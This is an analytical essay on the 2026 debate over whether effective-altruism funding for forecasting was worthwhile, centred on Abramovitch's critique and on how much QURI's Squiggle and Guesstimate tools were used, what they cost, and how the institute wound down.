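In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), Marcus Abramovitch argued that EA had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and had little to show for it. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year, so he stood to gain status if people thought forecasting mattered. He complained that EA had paid for tools, "even entire programming languages like Squiggle", when it should have started with a problem and then looked for a tool. He attributed the continued funding to culture, arguing that forecasting feels productive and is a fun game for people who like being right.

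The total is rough. Abramovitch listed the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, among the groups that had received millions. A staff member replied that it hadn't, and that it earned most of its money from projects for organisations that wanted help with decisions. Abramovitch said he had added up figures from the funder's spreadsheets and would correct the post. His argument would be much the same at $80 million, but the reply is evidence that some organisations pay for this kind of help.

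His central premise was that useful forecasting would have produced visible results by now. He could point to hens out of cages, lives saved by bed nets and AI laws that had "passed or almost passed", but to few decisions that forecasts had demonstrably improved. Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), wrote the longest reply. He said FRI had informed AI companies' policies on handling increasingly capable models and had advised senior US national security officials, but that he couldn't share most of the details.

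Readers can't give confidential successes much weight. Consultants do have to keep their clients' secrets, but a group with no influence could cite confidentiality too. A large funder could learn more by questioning the clients in private. Even real influence may not improve decisions. When the Swift Centre also mentioned work for AI companies, Abramovitch said that work was probably net negative.

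Rosenberg did give one public example. In an FRI tournament on existential risk, forecasters predicted that AI systems would soon max out most existing benchmarks, and found that people's disagreements about AI's effects were not about progress on those benchmarks. Open Philanthropy later invited proposals for better benchmarks, and FRI heard that the tournament had played a role. Abramovitch had asked for this kind of link between a forecast and a funding decision, but it is a single case and the funder was part of EA.

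Rosenberg also argued that the benefits of forecasting research are diffuse, like those of a think tank or a public data site such as Our World in Data. He cited mentions in newspapers and in the International AI Safety Report. Such mentions are weak evidence, but Abramovitch seems to approve of other work that would also be hard to justify by his standard. If AI laws that almost passed count as results, so does some of the policy research behind them, and its share of the credit is just as hard to trace. Rosenberg admitted that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream" he had long had for it.

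A LessWrong reader offered a smaller example, having used market odds on nuclear war to set a threshold for evacuating Lighthaven, a conference venue, and to decide how many emergency bags to keep there. Abramovitch found this interesting but didn't change his mind. Another reader pointed out that prices in such markets understate the risk, because nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end. Suppose the true chance of a nuclear strike on a city is 10%, and a quarter of such strikes would make money worthless. Bets would then pay out in 97.5 of 100 possible futures, 7.5 of which include a strike, so the market should settle at about 7.7%. A threshold based on market odds needs to account for this difference.

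Abramovitch thought that asking three smart people would be more useful than asking a crowd. A researcher who works on forecasts of social science experiments replied that this was also forecasting, and that people knew how well it worked only because someone had studied it. In the researcher's own data, averaging several forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments cut the remaining error by another 60%, leaving 16% of the original. Five forecasts gave much of the gain from averaging. This is good evidence about predicting experiments, but the record on AI is worse. Rosenberg conceded that both experts and superforecasters had often underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

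A Founders Pledge employee who had investigated a grant for forecasting at a security think tank saw little value in extra accuracy. The employee knew of no important institution that would respond differently to 63% and 65%. The employee thought forecasting was valuable because the process makes people choose useful questions and discover where they disagree. Most people interviewed for the investigation saw good forecasts as almost a by-product. If this view is right, a shared Squiggle model could help a team even when the model's numbers are poor, provided the team argues about the inputs.

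The Swift Centre and Abramovitch agreed that too much money had gone to platforms. Abramovitch took this as a sign that forecasting doesn't work, since funders who found it useful would have paid for forecasts directly. The Swift Centre's explanation was that funders had never properly paid for the work of getting institutions to use forecasts. The spending is consistent with both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

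The answer also depends on what counts as forecasting. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have influenced careers and donations. When a reader asked whether his criticism included work like *AI 2027*, Abramovitch said he was mostly talking about tournaments and markets. He said he also meant other kinds of forecasting, including *AI 2027*, but hadn't wanted to argue against it in that post. A funder could accept his case against forecasting platforms and still fund research like *AI 2027*.

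### Cheap AI forecasts

Rosenberg expected that AI would soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster to produce. A policy researcher could then ask the exact question that mattered, upload confidential documents and get a detailed explanation with the answer. AI could also work through the huge, tedious sets of "if we do this, what happens?" questions that decision-makers tend to want answered and prediction markets handle badly.

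Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had made a similar bet. Its *Request for Proposals* offered about $8–10 million for AI that would improve forecasting and reasoning. It predicted that AI forecasters would soon match or beat the best superforecasters, and named Squiggle AI as an example of existing work on tools that build forecasting models.

Lower prices should help most with small decisions. In 2019 Gooen guessed that hiring a group of superforecasters cost about $100,000. The oil company could easily afford that when its well might make $20 million or lose $100 million, so price probably never stopped such companies from hiring forecasters. A charity with a $130,000 course could not afford $100,000, but it might pay $1,000. It would still need to know which forecast would change its plans. AI may help with that too, by breaking a vague worry into questions with checkable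 answers.

Lifland had put AI forecasting tools among the grants he would be most excited about in 2024, but he worried that people wouldn't listen to them, because status and social circles shape so much of what people believe. The researcher on social science forecasts was more hopeful, suggesting that AI systems may use forecasts in their own work even where humans don't. If anyone can get a good forecast from a general-purpose model, a charitable funder may also have less reason to maintain a platform where people produce them.

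### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving had already closed its forecasting programme, by then called the Forecasting Fund, when Abramovitch's post appeared. In a notice dated 25 February 2026, it said it was winding the fund down and expected to support fewer of the AI proposals than it had planned. It lists the fund as inactive from 30 March, and says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as the one for AI. Neither notice gives a reason, so the closure is poor evidence that Coefficient Giving had come to agree with Abramovitch.

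One commenter said the fund had granted $15.9 million in 2025, and hoped that forecasting projects would now have to meet the same standards as everything else in the funds that took them over. Lifland had wanted that comparison. Abramovitch was glad the fund was closing, but still expected Coefficient Giving to spend at least $5 million a year on forecasting in 2026 and 2027.

Gooen does not appear to have replied to Abramovitch in public. In June 2026, in the comments on *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, he said that the fund had "closed fairly quickly" and that most EA funders were now focused on other areas. He came closest to addressing the argument itself when he wrote that people had long expected public prediction markets in the US to turn predatory, much like sports betting, and that this was one reason he preferred tournaments like those on Metaculus. He still saw serious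 uses for real-money markets, such as hedging. He had conceded much of the case against Manifold two years before Abramovitch's post, but he hasn't said whether the $100 million was well spent.

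## How much QURI's tools were used, and Gooen's own assessment

QURI stopped active work less than four months after Coefficient Giving announced the end of its Forecasting Fund. On 19 June 2026, in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen wrote that the institute would not develop new software or do new research. He had accepted a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind and would start the following week.

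Gooen said he had felt constrained by his budget for computing power and had become more worried that advanced AI would arrive soon. After "a lot of deliberation" he decided that the job at DeepMind had a higher expected value for him than continuing QURI. He gave no figures, so readers can't tell how close the choice was. He was also choosing between two jobs for himself, and QURI could have been an excellent use of donors' money even if the DeepMind job was the better choice for him.

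In a short review of the seven years, Gooen wrote that he thought the team had been fairly efficient for its size and budget, but too small to move as fast as he wanted. Sempere had worked full time on research for a few years, then Slava Matyuhin had worked on engineering Squiggle, and for the last year it had mainly been Gooen alone. QURI had built several pieces of software, published more than 90 posts on the EA Forum and advised several EA organisations. Gooen didn't say which projects had gone well or how many users the tools had, but he wrote that "impactful researchers" still used Guesstimate and Squiggle.

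Those two tools will stay online, along with RoastMyPost, which uses AI to review written posts. QURI will pay for hosting, install security updates and look at outside contributions when it can. It will formally close Metaforecast and Foretold, an early forecasting platform that had also stopped working. Gooen will stay on as president of the board, and QURI will have a few part-time contractors but no full-time staff. He said QURI had enough committed money for at least four years of basic maintenance. He didn't mention Longterm Wiki, a QURI project from 2026 with machine-written pages. According to its notice, it has not been actively maintained since May 2026, the month before the announcement.

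The next day, Dawn Drescher, who had co-founded a project to help donors find charities, offered to take over QURI and thought this would need about $1 million over two years. Gooen was friendly but discouraging, replying in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that QURI "doesn't really have much to take over, especially for research". It had a simple brand, a small community that knew its history, no staff and little intellectual property. He was hesitant even about handing it to someone who wanted to run Guesstimate and Squiggle.

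This is less serious than it sounds, because a successor can use Squiggle's open-source code and QURI's mostly free writing without owning the organisation. But it does mean that the programme still depended on Gooen after seven years.

### Why the tools did not become a business

Drescher also asked why Guesstimate and Squiggle hadn't worked as for-profit products, a question Gooen said he had heard many times. The question is relevant to whether the tools were useful, because yearly payments from a company are better evidence of software's value than visits to a free website.

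Gooen's main answer was that the market was small. He thought reaching a large one would probably have meant turning the tools into something else, and he wasn't sure what would succeed. He doubted Squiggle now offered enough to support a large company, especially as language models were changing the trade-offs around decision tools. He also had no obvious co-founder to handle the business side. His main goal had been to help EA and rationalist researchers, which he found more motivating than selling to ordinary companies.

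In a more detailed answer in November 2024, he said he had tried to turn Guesstimate into a business and found it difficult. He thought investors would push a start-up towards whatever made the most money, and might sell it or close it if it grew slowly. His example was Causal, a modelling tool that took venture capital, partly switched to financial modelling and was then bought. He also thought that people in EA and the companies that would pay well wanted quite different things, and that a two-person team couldn't serve both.

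These reasons explain why a nonprofit might have suited QURI better even if the tools were good. A free tool for grantmakers could do a lot of good even if few customers would pay for it. But the same reasons raise some doubt about the wider hope that explicit estimates would spread once software made them easy to produce. If numerical tools have a narrow market even among companies with money at stake, most organisations may not want to work this way.

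The remark about language models is also a change of emphasis. In 2024 Gooen expected AI to write a lot of Squiggle, which would have made the language more useful. By 2026 he saw better models as a reason to doubt Squiggle's commercial value, just as they had already made him less enthusiastic about scorable functions.

QURI had already faced a version of this problem in the comments on *Introducing Squiggle AI*, where it defended building a new language when Python already existed. It said most of the work behind Squiggle AI would carry over to another language, and that the tool might one day produce only Python. It didn't think it had made the wrong choice, because Squiggle's interface suited this kind of estimation and QURI could easily customise it, but it admitted that maintaining a language was a lot of work. When AI writes the code, it matters less that a language is easy for people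 to write, though such a language may still help them read and check the result.

### Who used them

Around the start of 2024, Elizabeth, a writer on the EA Forum, listed projects that seemed to deserve more money, and included QURI mainly because Gooen had worked on forecasting for so long. Lorenzo Buonanno replied with his reasons for not donating to them. He found Squiggle technically very impressive but didn't fully understand its purpose, and QURI didn't seem to have many users after four years. He counted the failure of Foretold as a small point against QURI, and was more hopeful about Carlo, a for-profit competitor.

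Gooen answered that two years was a fairer count, because Squiggle's public code history showed very little development in the first two years. He agreed there were fewer users than he would have liked. He pointed to several EA groups that had used Squiggle publicly, and said QURI was working with a few EA organisations on mostly private setups. Buonanno thanked him and added a note that his own original comment was somewhat wrong.

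The correction to the dates was reasonable, but it did not address Buonanno's doubt about Squiggle's purpose. In November 2024 Gooen gave a lower figure for the work on Squiggle, fewer than two full-time people for less than two years. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier count unless the later figure excludes time spent on other projects.

The fullest public account of the tools' use comes from November 2024. *How would your project use extra funding?* (Tremlett, 2024) invited organisations to explain what they would do with more donations. On 21 November, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier asked Gooen how many active users the tools had, whether they had any standout successes, and how far EA and AI safety organisations had adopted them.

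Gooen posted activity charts for Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub, but his written answer didn't say how many users they had. He said Guesstimate was still much more popular than Squiggle. Use of Guesstimate was fairly steady but fell slowly each year, which he attributed partly to QURI doing little more than maintaining it. He described use of Squiggle Hub as "limited", but believed that a fair amount of Squiggle modelling happened in the public Playground, a web page where people can run code. QURI couldn't measure activity there very well.

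He also warned that organisations often build models in batches and then leave them alone for months. This can make a monthly count misleading. If 60 organisations each used Squiggle for two months a year, about 10 would be active in an average month. The chart would look the same if 10 organisations used it all year, and outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

Gooen named a model at the FTX Future Fund as a standout success. The fund was a large EA funder financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked there, did much of the work on the model, which made very comprehensive estimates of the fund's grants. Gooen dated the project to 2023, but it must have been earlier, because he said it ended with FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. He said that no user since had been as ambitious, and that several people at the Centre for Effective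 Altruism (CEA), Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund had used the tools, mostly in private.

There were public examples too. CEA had published a Squiggle model of what it costs an organisation when an employee leaves, and linked others in an appeal for funds. Michael Dickens had used one for some of his cost-effectiveness estimates. *tobytrem's quick takes* used one to estimate how much money the EA Forum's donation election had moved, arguing that the $30,000 raised directly was only part of the total.

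Another example appeared in Tremlett's thread a few days before Gooen answered. The Shrimp Welfare Project buys equipment that stuns shrimp before slaughter. Each stunner costs $55,000, and a producer who receives one agrees to stun at least 120 million shrimp a year. The charity's figure of more than 2,000 shrimp per dollar per year comes from these numbers. Angelina Li objected that its cost-effectiveness numbers seemed to leave out overheads such as salaries. Aaron Boddy of the charity told her where to find them in its Guesstimate model, and she withdrew the objection the same evening.

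This is a small example of what Gooen had hoped for, in which a reader questioned an estimate and the public model showed what it included. The model didn't show which figure a donor should use. Boddy explained that the figure on the charity's website included overheads, while the one in the appeal didn't, because other grants already covered them. He thought the right figure for an extra dollar was somewhere between the two.

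### Gooen's verdict in 2024

Gooen wrote in a fundraising thread that the results were "not as impressive as I'd like". He said that if QURI had only been trying to build an ordinary web application, he would have called it a minor success of uncertain cost-effectiveness, especially given what else the team could have done. His assessment was close to what Buonanno had said.

He rated QURI more highly as a research project. For little money, a tiny team had made a usable programming language with its own interactive environment and charts, and had tried out ideas such as relative value functions, which had seen some use. He also valued QURI's writing about where forecasting should go, and believed QURI had one of the most ambitious and coherent visions in the field.

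An experiment can be worthwhile even if nobody adopts the product, as long as other people learn from it. Coefficient Giving's mention of Squiggle AI in its request for proposals is some evidence that they did. But almost any little-used software could be called an experiment afterwards. The defence would be stronger if QURI had said in advance what level of use would count as a failure, or if another team had said what it built differently because of Squiggle.

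Gooen had run several Squiggle workshops and thought they had gone decently, but he still believed it would take far more training to get most EA organisations to write many more cost-effectiveness models. He therefore doubted that QURI should focus on getting more people to write models themselves. Price was not the only obstacle, because people also had to learn a skill that they might need only a few times a year.

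### What QURI cost

By June 2022, QURI had received more than $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the FTX Future Fund. When FTX collapsed, QURI lost both a funder and its most ambitious user.

On 16 November 2024, Gooen said QURI had raised $62,000 for 2025, again from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and needed about $200,000 more. Its two employees, both senior software engineers, cost roughly $200,000 together, including taxes and health care. Rethink Priorities, the research group that handled QURI's finances, took 14% for overheads. On a budget of $262,000, that left about $25,000 to $30,000 for servers, software and everything else.

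A commenter was surprised that QURI had raised only 24% of its budget with the new year so close. Gooen said QURI had a few months of reserves and was talking to another donor, but might not be able to keep both employees for another year. He still hoped to grow to as many as five to seven full-time staff within one to five years, but QURI shrank instead.

In 2026 Gooen listed Coefficient Giving, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Foresight Institute and several independent donors among QURI's past funders, but gave no amounts. He told Drescher that raising money had never been easy, even though QURI had mostly asked for much less than $1 million at a time. Weak funding is some evidence that informed donors doubted the work, but it is limited because Gooen could name only two main funding options in 2024, and a field with two large funders can lose half its support when one of them changes its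 priorities.

### From use to better decisions

Sempere drew diagrams of how QURI's work was supposed to lead to good outcomes. Gooen, who had seen an earlier version, thought they included the right things and had helped him and Sempere, who were then QURI's only staff, agree on what they were doing. He also found them messy. He suggested cutting about 30% of the boxes and running the arrows from left to right, and said he wouldn't blame anyone who took one look and gave up. Some of the causal paths seemed fairly ad hoc to him, and he thought it would be hard to win broad support with the diagrams.

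User counts are weak evidence of how much good a tool does. In a simplified case, a model helps only if a decision-maker reads it, the decision changes as a result, and the new choice turns out better than the old one. Counting models measures none of these steps. If each step has a one-in-two chance, one model in eight improves a decision, but if each has a one-in-five chance, only one in 125 does. The same number of models could therefore produce almost sixteen times as much benefit in the first case as in the second.

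The size of the decision matters even more. Suppose 5,000 small models each save someone half an hour, worth $20. The total is $100,000, less than half of QURI's $262,000 budget for 2025. Now suppose that, because of one model, a funder moves $5 million from an average project to one that does 10% more good per dollar. The gain is equivalent to $500,000 of average grants, nearly twice that budget. So Gooen could be right that the tools were valuable even if very few people used them.

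But this argument depends on identifying an actual grant that changed. If there was a 50% chance that the funder would have moved the money anyway, the expected gain falls to $250,000, which no longer covers a single year's costs. The FTX model is the example closest to a large decision. Gooen named the fund and the person who built the model, but he didn't name a grant that came out differently because of it.

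Even a published model tied to a real budget may have little to do with the funding decision. One reader of CEA's case for funding objected that CEA couldn't justify spending $2 million a year on the EA Forum with a calculation about $11,000 a year, or six hours a week at $38 an hour. Even if the arithmetic was correct, the calculation covered only about half a percent of the spending.

Better evidence, if it exists, is probably in the private work for funders. Gooen said in 2024 that he wasn't sure how much detail he could give about that work, but hoped more of it would eventually become public. Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund could help by naming one grant that a Squiggle model changed and saying what they would have funded without it.
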